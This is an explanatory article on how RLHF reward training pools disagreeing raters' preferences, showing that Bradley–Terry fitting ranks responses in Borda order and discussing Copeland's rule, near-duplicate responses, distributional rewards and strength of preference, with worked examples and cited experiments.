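# Borda count and approval voting as ways to pool raters' preferences into one reward for training AI, and how strategic raters distort them

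## How do many raters' judgements become one reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers collect the judgements and use them to fit a reward model, a function that predicts which answers people will prefer by giving each answer a single number, its reward. They then train the AI model to give answers with high rewards.

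Raters often disagree, but standard reward training still produces only one reward. The procedure that combines their judgements therefore acts as a voting rule, even if nobody designed it as one. It can be analysed using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. Standard reward training closely resembles Borda count, a rule that scores each option by how many rivals voters rank below it. Approval voting, in which voters mark every option they find acceptable, is close to what users already do when they press a thumbs-up button.

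### From prompts to comparisons

A chatbot starts as a base model, a neural network that has learned from a very large corpus to predict text. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes such a model as a "document generator" that post-training turns into an assistant. RLHF is part of post-training.

Developers first assemble prompts and sample two or more responses to each, preferably from a recent version of the model in training. Raters, who are people or models standing in for people, then compare, rank, approve or score the responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the response a rater picks only has to be better than the others shown, so it may not be good or even correct. Human judgements are expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small.

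A rater may choose between two responses, rank a longer list, score one response from 1 to 5, or give it a thumbs up or down. Some interfaces also record how strongly the rater prefers one response, and Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale. Developers discard most of this detail before training. They break a ranking of three responses into three pairwise comparisons and reduce a graded preference to a winner and a loser. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course that almost everyone trains on these pairwise labels and stores any ratings separately.

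### Fitting the reward model

Write x for a prompt, y and z for two responses to it, and r(x, y) for the reward of y. The standard way to get from comparisons to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It sets the chance that y beats z to

P(y beats z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change them.

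Fitting means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded judgements most probable. That is the same as minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))).

The sum runs over all comparisons in the dataset, where y⁺ is the response the rater preferred and y⁻ is the one they rejected. A comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores y⁺ higher than y⁻ by 2, and about 2.13 if it scores y⁺ lower by 2. The loss has no term for who made the comparison, so two labels from one person count the same as one label each from two people.

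### Training on the reward

The model in training is a policy, written π: for each prompt x it gives every possible response y a probability π(y | x). Training raises the average reward of the policy's responses and penalises it for moving away from the starting policy, π_base. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this field, the policy maximises

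average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; it is zero when the two are identical. The number β is the optimisation strength. A large β makes the penalty cheap and lets training push hard towards high reward. (Papers often use the same letter for the weight on the penalty, which is the reciprocal of this β.)

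If training could choose the probabilities freely, the best policy would have an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here π* is the optimal policy. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerator over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The numerator multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Real training adjusts a neural network's weights and only approximates this policy.

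A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), relies on the same formula. Solving it for the reward gives r(x, y) = (1/β) × log(π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)), plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt and so cancels when two responses are compared. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains that DPO can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The data still contain the raters' disagreements, which have to be reconciled when the policy is fitted.

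### Human and AI labels in 2026

Language models now do much of the labelling in place of people. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert says this practice, called AI feedback, "became the default" after some early debate. Cost is one reason, as he estimates $1 to $10 or more for a human preference label and less than one cent for an AI label. He also repeats a rule of thumb from those debates that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias.

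*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that an AI judge prefers one response to another and the probability that humans do. It treats a small human-labelled dataset and a larger AI-labelled one as draws from these two different probabilities. Collecting more labels from the same AI judge does not reduce the difference.

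Human comparisons are still in use. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks and synthetic data from other models among its training sources. Laboratories have not made public how much of each kind of label goes into their newest models. Rubrics, lists of criteria for grading a response, have also become common. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference labels as the two dominant forms of supervision in areas where answers can't be checked automatically.

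When an AI labels the pairs, people can still disagree about how it should label them. If one judge model labels every pair, its labels are in effect all the votes, and whoever writes its instructions decides what those votes will be. In Constitutional AI, a written list of principles guides the AI judge, and people still have to agree on the principles. Halpern and colleagues make this point when they describe the constitution as itself a product of preference aggregation.

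### Why disagreement is more than noise

Reward fitting began as a problem of statistical estimation. It assumed that a true reward exists and that each rater reports it with random errors, so conflicting labels are mistakes that more data will average out. This works well enough where raters mostly agree, for instance on whether a summary contains an error. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) object that when raters have different values, the same fit is a rather opaque way of combining their preferences.

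For example, five raters judge three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. Three rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0.

If a large population of raters splits in the same proportions, no Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce these figures. A's reward must be about 0.4 higher than B's for A to beat B 60% of the time, and B's must be far higher than C's for B to beat C always or almost always. A would then beat C nearly always, yet A beats C only 60% of the time. The labels come from two groups who want different things, not from one shared reward plus random error, so asking the same people again would return the same split.

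The fit will still produce rewards for A, B and C. Those rewards determine whether a response that three people like best and two like least ranks above a response that nobody puts last. Collecting more labels cannot settle which should rank higher, because people who know all five rankings can still disagree about it.

### Borda count, approval voting and the tests for a rule

A voting rule takes everyone's ballots and returns a winner or, in some versions, a ranking of all the options. In reward training, the responses are the candidates.

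Borda count gives each response one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. Dividing a response's total by the maximum possible gives the share of its pairwise contests that it wins across all ballots. In the example, the maximum is 10 because there are five ballots and each response has two rivals.

| Response | Points from each of the three raters (A, B, C) | Points from each of the two raters (B, C, A) | Borda points | Share of pairwise wins |
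|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |

B wins under Borda count, although a majority prefers A to each rival. A response that beats every rival head-to-head, as A does here, is called a Condorcet winner. Some sets of ballots have no Condorcet winner, because majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

In approval voting, each rater marks any number of responses as acceptable, and the response with the most marks wins. The same rankings can produce different winners, depending on which responses raters find acceptable. If three raters favour A, two favour B, and each approves only their favourite, A wins by 3 to 2. But if the three who favour A also approve B, B wins by 5 to 3.

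Social choice theorists judge rules by the properties they guarantee, and three of these matter for rewards. Pareto optimality, or unanimity, means that if every rater prefers y to z, then y gets the higher reward. All five raters prefer B to C, so a Pareto-optimal method has to score B above C. Monotonicity means that when a rater changes their judgement in a response's favour, its standing never falls. If one of the two raters who put A last moved it up to second place, A's standing should not fall. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting their judgements. Borda count is not strategyproof, and the three raters who prefer A have an obvious motive to misreport.

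The choice of rule can matter more than it does with these five raters. Conitzer and colleagues give a case with 23 voters in which 4 rank the options A, B, C, 4 rank them A, C, B, 9 rank them B, C, A, 4 rank them C, A, B and 2 rank them C, B, A. Three rules elect three different winners from these ballots. Borda count elects C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, eliminates C first and elects A over B by 12 votes to 11. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so ranked pairs drops the narrowest of these majorities, A over B, and elects B.

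When preparing data, developers can make such a choice without noticing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) draws on several datasets of human preferences, including HelpSteer3, whose labels record a majority vote among raters, and WQ-LMArena, whose labels each come from a single person. Majority labels for the five raters would show that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, but not that two of the raters put A last. A reward fitted to those three labels would place A first, but one fitted to all fifteen individual comparisons, with each response free to take any score, would place B first. The latter result follows from a theorem that links the Bradley–Terry loss to Borda count.

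### Where training departs from an election

In a textbook election, every voter ranks every candidate on a fixed list, but a reward model has to score responses that nobody judged. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, stress that raters see only samples from an infinite space of prompts and responses, that each rater sees few of the samples, and that few raters see any given one. The reward model must extend their judgements to new prompts and responses and, as Halpern and colleagues add, to the wider population of users. It does this through shared parameters, so a comparison on one prompt can change the reward for a response to another. Because the scores depend on one another in this way, a property that a voting rule guarantees on complete ballots may not hold.

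A reward also differs from an election result because it matters only through the policy trained on it. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C equal their shares of pairwise wins, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, and the starting policy gives each response the same probability. At an optimisation strength of 1, the formula for the optimal policy gives B about 40%, A 36% and C 24%. At 10, B gets 73% and A 27%. At 50, B gets more than 99%, so the model almost never gives A, the majority's favourite, even though B leads by only one Borda point.

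The starting policy also matters. If the model originally gave A 90% of the probability and B and C 5% each, then at a strength of 10 it would still answer with A about 87% of the time. B would rise only to 13%, despite winning the vote.

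## Does standard reward training already use Borda count?

Standard reward training ranks responses in Borda order when each response's score can take any value and the choice of which pairs to compare does not depend on what raters think of them. These conditions are idealised and real training meets them only partly, but Borda count is still a good first description of how the Bradley–Terry loss settles disagreements. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of voting and auction rules that computers learn from data, An and Du (2026) treat the loss function as the voting rule and name Borda count as the most notable case.

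### The theorem and its proof

Fix one prompt and a list of n responses to it. Write p(y, z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z, counting a tie as half. The Borda score of y, written Borda(y), is the average of p(y, z) over its n − 1 rivals, or in other words its share of pairwise wins. Suppose that there are unlimited comparisons and that every pair of responses comes up equally often. If r* is a finite reward function that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, then

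r*(y) > r*(z) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(z).

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that uses only the slope of the loss. With unlimited data the loss is, up to a constant factor,

L(r) = −Σ p(y, z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. Each pair therefore contributes two terms, one for the raters who prefer y and one for those who prefer z.

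Now raise r(y) slightly and see how the two terms for the pair y, z change. The slope of −log σ(t) is σ(t) − 1. The term for raters who prefer y changes at the rate p(y, z) × (σ(r(y) − r(z)) − 1), which is negative, because a higher r(y) fits their labels better. The term for raters who prefer z changes at the rate (1 − p(y, z)) × σ(r(y) − r(z)), which is positive. Most of this cancels when the two are added, and what remains is σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z), the predicted share of wins minus the observed share. Summing over all rivals gives

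slope of L in r(y) = Σ [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z)].

At a minimum every such slope is zero. Dividing by n − 1 then gives the first-order condition:

average predicted win rate of y = average observed win rate of y = Borda(y).

The last step turns this equality into a ranking. Add σ(0) = 1/2 to the sum of predicted win rates, as if y also competed against itself, and define

f(t) = Σ σ(t − r*(z)),

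where the sum now runs over all n responses. The first-order condition becomes f(r*(y)) = (n − 1) × Borda(y) + 1/2. The function f is the same for every response, and it always rises with t. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse also holds.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove the theorem with an added penalty on the squares of the rewards, which is commonly used to keep rewards from growing too large. The penalty adds a multiple of t to f, but f still rises with t, so the ranking is unchanged.

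The result also holds for DPO, whose implied reward rises with the ratio π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x). Under the same conditions, training multiplies the probability of the Borda winner by the largest factor.

### From chess tournaments to RLHF

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who worked on chess ratings in the late 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. According to Halpern and colleagues, the equality between predicted and observed win rates appears in Zermelo's work, and several later authors found it again. All of them assumed that the win probabilities came from a Bradley–Terry model. In that case the raters share one set of rewards and there is no real conflict to settle.

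*Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) came closest to the theorem's present form. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF in 2023. Their version covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes the rater's identity, the criterion the rater was applying, facts only the rater could see, and passing errors of judgement. A single rater who judges some pairs on helpfulness and others on safety therefore produces the same kind of implicit vote as two people who disagree.

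### The fitted rewards of the five raters

The five raters (three rank the responses A, B, C and two B, C, A) give average win rates of 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. Only differences between rewards matter, so A's reward can be set to 0. Writing b and c for the rewards of B and C, the first-order conditions for A and B are

σ(−b) + σ(−c) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

σ(b) + σ(b − c) = 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4.

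The condition for C then holds automatically. The solution is b ≈ 0.31 and c ≈ −1.24, so the fitted rewards put B first, A second and C third, as Borda count does.

| Contest | Observed share of raters | Share predicted by the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A beats C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B beats C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The predicted averages match the actual ones, although the predictions for all three contests are wrong. A's predicted shares of 0.42 and 0.78 average 0.60, and B's of 0.58 and 0.82 average 0.70. The model predicts that most raters will prefer B to A, when most prefer A. Placing B above A increases the loss on the labels that compare those two, but it brings the prediction for B against C closer to B's unanimous win. Over all fifteen comparisons, the best fit has a loss of about 8.39, only slightly below the loss of about 8.47 for the best fit that does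 not place B above A.

The fit understates A's share against B, B's share against C, and C's share against A, each by about 0.18. This happens because, as Hamilton and colleagues describe, once the number of comparisons per pair is fixed, the Bradley–Terry estimates depend only on each item's total number of wins. Reversing one win of A over B, one of B over C and one of C over A leaves all three totals unchanged, so it cannot change the fitted rewards.

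The theorem determines the order of the rewards but not the gaps between them. B leads A by 0.1 in average win rate and by 0.31 in reward. With equal starting probabilities and an optimisation strength of 10, the optimal policy gives B a probability of about 95% with the fitted rewards, compared with 73% when the win rates served as rewards.

### When the conditions fail

Pairs rarely come up equally often, because developers sample responses from a model that produces some much more often than others. If both members of each pair are independent draws from the same source, Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem still applies. A response's Borda score becomes its chance of beating a random draw from that source, so wins against common responses count for more than wins against rare ones. Suppose the model produces A and B twice as often as C. Raters compare A with B twice as often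 as they compare either with C, and A and B receive equal rewards. If C is any rarer, A comes first, even though the raters' opinions haven't changed.

Raters may never compare some pairs. If nobody compares A with C, B still wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, but A's fitted reward is higher than B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. B's wins over C now only lower C's reward. Each response is compared with a different set of responses, so win rates no longer determine the order of the rewards.

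An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) note in *Differential Voting* that the Bradley–Terry loss on a single pair of responses recovers the majority's choice. Borda count and majority rule can differ only when a prompt has three or more responses, or when the reward model links the scores of responses to different prompts.

Which pairs get compared can also depend on raters' opinions. Suppose an interface lets raters choose what to compare, and only the three who like A best compare it with C. A would then beat C in every recorded comparison and receive the highest reward. The fitted rewards would follow the Borda scores of the recorded votes, which differ from the Borda scores of all five raters.

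With little data, the loss may have no finite minimum. If a response has never won a comparison, lowering its reward always improves the fit. Hamilton and colleagues give Lester Ford's exact condition, from 1957, for a finite minimum to exist: however the responses are divided into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. The five raters' preferences meet this condition, even though all five prefer B to C, because C sometimes beats A and A sometimes beats B. Where the condition fails, the size of the rewards depends on the penalty or on when training stops.

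The theorem's least realistic assumption is that each response's score can be set independently of the others. A real reward model computes all scores from shared parameters, which can break even unanimity, the guarantee that if every rater prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score. The theorem also depends on the logistic function, which makes the two slopes in the proof cancel. The main alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses the normal distribution and has no such exact result, though Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar fits.

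### Majority labels give Copeland's rule

Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent projects keep only the majority's label for each pair and discard the split as noise. By the theorem, this step changes the voting rule, because p(y, z) becomes 1 if most raters prefer y to z and 0 if most prefer z. The average of p(y, z) over all rivals is then the share of majority contests that y wins. Ranking by this share is Copeland's rule, and Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the fitted rewards follow it. A Condorcet winner always comes first under this rule.

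In the running example, A wins two majority contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A moves ahead of B. No finite rewards minimize the loss on these labels, because spreading the three rewards further apart always lowers it. With one loss term per pair and a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared rewards, the rewards are about 1.76 for A, 0 for B and −1.76 for C. B's unanimous win over C now counts the same as A's 3–2 win over B. If the majorities form a cycle, as with the 23 voters described earlier, each response wins one contest and all three receive the same reward.

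Xiao and colleagues offer this as a reason why RLHF works well in practice. Labels are expensive, so developers usually pay for only one per pair. Every recorded p(y, z) is then already 0 or 1, so standard training coincides with Copeland's rule and finds the Condorcet winner whenever the labels contain one.

That winner depends on which labels were recorded, however, and may not be the population's favourite. Suppose one of the five raters, picked at random each time, labels each pair. A then beats both rivals with probability 0.36, and B beats both with probability 0.40. In the remaining 24% of cases, each response wins once and all three tie. The average number of wins is 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, which equals each response's average Borda score. If a reward model learns from thousands of similar prompts and scores them alike, it in effect averages over such draws. Collecting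 one label per pair therefore does little to prevent Borda-like results when the same disagreement recurs across prompts.

Developers could also deliberately choose another rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Copeland's rule needs only the pairwise shares p(y, z). Among rules that give points by rank, though, Borda count is the only one that these shares determine. If one rater ranks three responses B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, every pair ties 1–1. If the rankings are instead A, B, C and C, B, A, every pair still ties, but A now has a first place and B has none. The pairwise shares are the same in both cases, so they can't determine the result of a rule that counts first places.

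An and colleagues design loss functions to reproduce Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. Their guarantee for the Copeland loss covers only the direction of one pair at a time. Over several pairs, if the raters' split labels are used unchanged and the smoothing is sharp, this loss also favors the ranking that agrees with the most labels, which is Kemeny's rule. To get Copeland's rule reliably, a developer has to take the majority label on each pair first.

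### Experiments with hidden disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem in 2023 on artificial data. Each option was a number a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth a, and a hidden, fair coin toss decided whether each of the others was worth 2a or nothing. Every option was worth a on average, so a method that averaged values would have ranked larger numbers higher.

Borda count ranks them differently. An option just below 0.8 beats about 90% of the others on average, but an option at 0.8 beats only about 45%, because on half the tosses it is worth nothing and loses to almost everything. Even the option at 1 scores only 0.55. The rewards that standard fitting produced followed these Borda scores closely and departed from the average values.

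Their second experiment used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of chatbot responses on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The two criteria stood in for two groups of voters. In the original data, a reward model could predict the criterion from the prompt, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time, which the researchers describe as similar to the agreement between Anthropic's own researchers and its raters.

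They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model, as a reward model on helpfulness labels, harmlessness labels, or both. The test set had 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into harmful output. The model trained on helpfulness alone rewarded the harmful response more in 52.4% of the pairs. The harmlessness model did so in 3.7%, but its helpfulness judgments matched those of human raters only 49.5% of the time, about chance. The combined model rewarded the harmful response more in 25.1% of the pairs and matched human raters on helpfulness 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model.

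Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the 25.1% to Borda-style pooling, in which a very helpful answer can gain enough from its helpfulness to outweigh the other criterion. The result is consistent with that explanation, but many other ways of compromising between the two criteria would also give an intermediate figure. The synthetic test is better evidence for the theorem. The chatbot experiment shows that a single reward can hide a serious conflict in its training data, but it only measured how reward models scored existing responses and did not train a chatbot on the rewards.

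### Rewards as distributions

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy called distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. The range represents disagreement in the data, so it should stay wide even with unlimited labels.

One version gives each response y a normal distribution with mean μ(y) and standard deviation s(y). The predicted chance that y beats z is the chance that a random draw from y's distribution exceeds a draw from z's:

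P(y beats z) = Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²)).

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and as before, fitting maximizes the probability of the recorded labels. The other version, called categorical, spreads each response's probability over ten evenly spaced reward levels and counts it as half a win when the levels drawn for two responses are equal.

The fitted distributions give a measure of hidden disagreement called r², the share of the variation in reward that depends on the response itself. A lower r² means more hidden disagreement. In the normal version, r² was 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both. In the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the criteria lowered r² in both versions, but 0.53 was the result for mixed labels in the normal version and for harmlessness labels alone in the categorical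 version. An r² is therefore hard to interpret without a similar dataset to compare it against.

Developers can also use the distributions to avoid risk, by scoring each response by its 1% quantile, the level that 99% of its distribution exceeds, instead of its mean. A response that is excellent by one criterion and terrible by the other then scores badly. The next table compares the methods, all with the mixed labels.

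| Reward model | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, scored by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best version scored the harmful response higher in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, and its helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points lower. All of the improvement came from the cautious scoring. With mean scores, both distributional models scored the harmful response higher more often than the standard model did.

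When the disagreement is between people, cautious scoring can rank the majority's favorite last. The normal version can match the five raters' pairwise shares almost perfectly by giving A a mean of about 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, and giving B and C means close to 0, with B just ahead and hardly any spread in either. A then comes first when scored by the mean, but drops to about −2.1 and comes last when scored by the 1% quantile, although three of the five raters like A best and C least. Choosing the quantile is therefore another choice of voting rule, and it comes close to letting a minority with a strong objection veto an option.

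*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of a general family of probabilistic reward models. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) covers a proof that pairwise labels alone cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. The two pairs of raters whose votes all tied illustrate this, because any distribution fitted to their pairwise shares must be the same for both pairs. Halpern and colleagues describe models with more structure, in which two comparisons from each rater are enough to recover the mix of types. Both approaches need a record of which judgements came from the same person, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not use.

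## What does a Borda reward favour, and what does it miss?

Suppose every rater answers honestly and the reward model ranks responses in exact Borda order. In the five-rater example, three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Training then pushes the model towards B, although three of the five prefer A. Whether that is a good result depends on how much each rater loses when they don't get their favourite, and comparisons contain little information about that.

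### Broad support

A has more first places, but B wins because two raters rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, so a polarising response scores badly even if a narrow majority loves it. Broad acceptability is a reasonable aim for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer. People on both sides of a political dispute may accept a careful summary of it more readily than an essay arguing for the other side.

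Borda count also uses each rater's whole ranking, whereas a count of first places would ignore the fact that two raters put A last. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, defends the rule on this basis. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem includes a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how each voter ranks those two. Maskin accepts that this condition prevents vote-splitting, in which one candidate takes support from another and lets a third win, but objects that it also stops a rule from reflecting how strongly voters feel. He proposes a weaker condition that lets intensity count, and proves that Borda count is the only rule that satisfies it along with several standard requirements. His proof assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's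 independence condition in finite societies*, extend it to finite numbers of voters by adding a requirement that small changes in voters' preferences should not affect the result too much.

A ranked ballot can show how strongly a rater prefers one option to another only through the number of options ranked between them. The three raters who prefer A to B rank nothing between them, while the two who prefer B rank C in between. Borda count treats the wider gap as a stronger preference. Each of the two adds 2 points to B's lead over A, each of the three subtracts 1, and B wins by 1 point. With a fixed list of candidates, the gap may be a fair guess about strength of preference. It is a worse guess in reward training, because the responses that could fall between A and B are whatever the model happened to generate.

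Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same five ballots, with colours in place of responses, and call the result counterintuitive. Halpern and colleagues repeat an older complaint that Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. An and Du suggest that chatbots may sound like "the safe average" partly for this reason, as well as because developers train them to be cautious. Their suggestion is a prediction from the theory and would be hard to test, because strong optimisation also makes a model repeat a few high-reward responses, whatever rule produced the rewards.

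### The pool of responses

If the raters see only A and B, A wins by 3 to 2. Adding C, which nobody ranks above B, makes B the winner by 7 points to 6, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B. A wins 60% of its comparisons against either rival, so its average win rate doesn't depend on the mix of rivals. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its average rises with each response like C that is added to the pool.

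Near-duplicates have the same effect. The next table assumes that raters split evenly between two versions of the same response.

| Responses in the pool | A's share of wins | B's share of wins | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| A, B, two versions of C | 0.60 | 0.80 | B |
| A, three versions of B, C | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie |
| Three versions of A, B, C | 0.55 | 0.55 | Tie |
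| Four versions of A, B, C | 0.54 | 0.52 | A |

B comes first exactly when versions of C make up more than a fifth of the pool. Extra versions of B lower its score because they take the place of C, its easiest opponent.

Near-duplicates are common in AI training because a language model tends to give the same few answers to a prompt in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of wordings depends as much on how developers sample and filter responses as on what people prefer. Developers can merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

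Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very close to an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and barely changes the others. They prove that standard reward fitting fails this test and propose a weighted version that passes it. Their method represents each response as a point in space. Its weight, w(y), is the share of the whole space that lies closer to y than to any other response in the pool. The term for each pair y, z in the Bradley–Terry loss is then multiplied by w(y) × w(z), and the fitted rewards follow a weighted Borda score:

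weighted score of y = Σ w(z) × p(y, z).

As before, p(y, z) is the share of raters who prefer y to z. The sum is over every response z in the pool, including y itself, with p(y, y) = 1/2.

Their illustration places three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a unit square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375 respectively. If a near-copy of the third response is added at (0.9, 1), it gets a weight of about 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, not far above the original's 0.375, and the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

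Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward, but those about art overtook them when the researchers added near-duplicates to the data. With weighted fitting, the rewards hardly changed. Because the test used one prompt and simulated raters, it shows that near-duplicates can change a learned reward, but not how often this happens.

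The weights still depend on how distance is measured. For the five raters, the method ranks B first if the region closest to C fills more than a fifth of the space, and A first if it fills less. The choice of embedding (the procedure that turns text into points) and of the space around it can therefore decide the winner. The guarantee also assumes that raters' judgements change gradually with distance. Two medical answers that differ only in whether they recommend 5 mg or 50 mg of a drug might lie very close together in an embedding, but a doctor would judge them very differently.

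### Strength of feeling

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but students who needed the grant to afford college lose a great deal.

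Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes, and reading about the grant lowers each one's utility, a numerical measure of how much someone values an outcome, by 1 unit. Each low-income student gains 10 units. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, yet it loses 80% of the comparisons. If the low-income students gained only 1 unit each, mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.6 units, but the comparison results would be the same.

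The five raters' rankings don't determine whether A or B has the higher average utility. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the three raters who like A best give it 1 and C 0, and the other two give B 1, C 0.1 and A 0. If the three value B at 0.9, B's average utility is 0.94 and A's is 0.60. If they value B at 0.1, B's average drops to 0.46 and A is the better choice. Borda count picks B both times because the rankings are identical. In the second case, it ranks B above A even though the majority agrees with average utility about every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

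Raters' inconsistency helps a little. If they contradict themselves more often on close calls than on clear ones, how often they choose each response gives some information about how strongly they prefer it. The Bradley–Terry model assumes this, but its logistic curve flattens out, so very strong and fairly strong preferences produce nearly the same answers. Suppose 32% of raters prefer y to z by 4 units and the other 68% prefer z by 1. About half of all comparisons then favour y, just as they would if everyone were indifferent, although y is better by about 0.6 units on average. Swapping y and z makes z better by the same amount but leaves the data unchanged, so more data can't distinguish these populations. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two kinds of rater, two responses and unlimited comparisons, every method can miss the true average rewards by an arbitrarily large amount.

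Borda count orders responses by average utility when raters disagree to a similar extent about all of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this when raters' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a Borda score is an average of percentiles. Each rater contributes the response's position in their own ranking, however much more they like it than the next one. This usually gives extreme utilities less weight than averaging the utilities would. That harms the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme demands, an influence the researchers consider a real danger.

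Richer feedback could recover some of the missing information. A least-squares fit to numerical scores converges to average utility if raters report their utilities on a common scale. Halpern and colleagues list other options, including asking raters to choose the best of three responses and recording how long they take to decide. They add that a developer could aim for something other than average utility. A response worth 2 to every rater has the same average as one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest, but a developer who cared about equality would choose the first.

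### How large the loss can be

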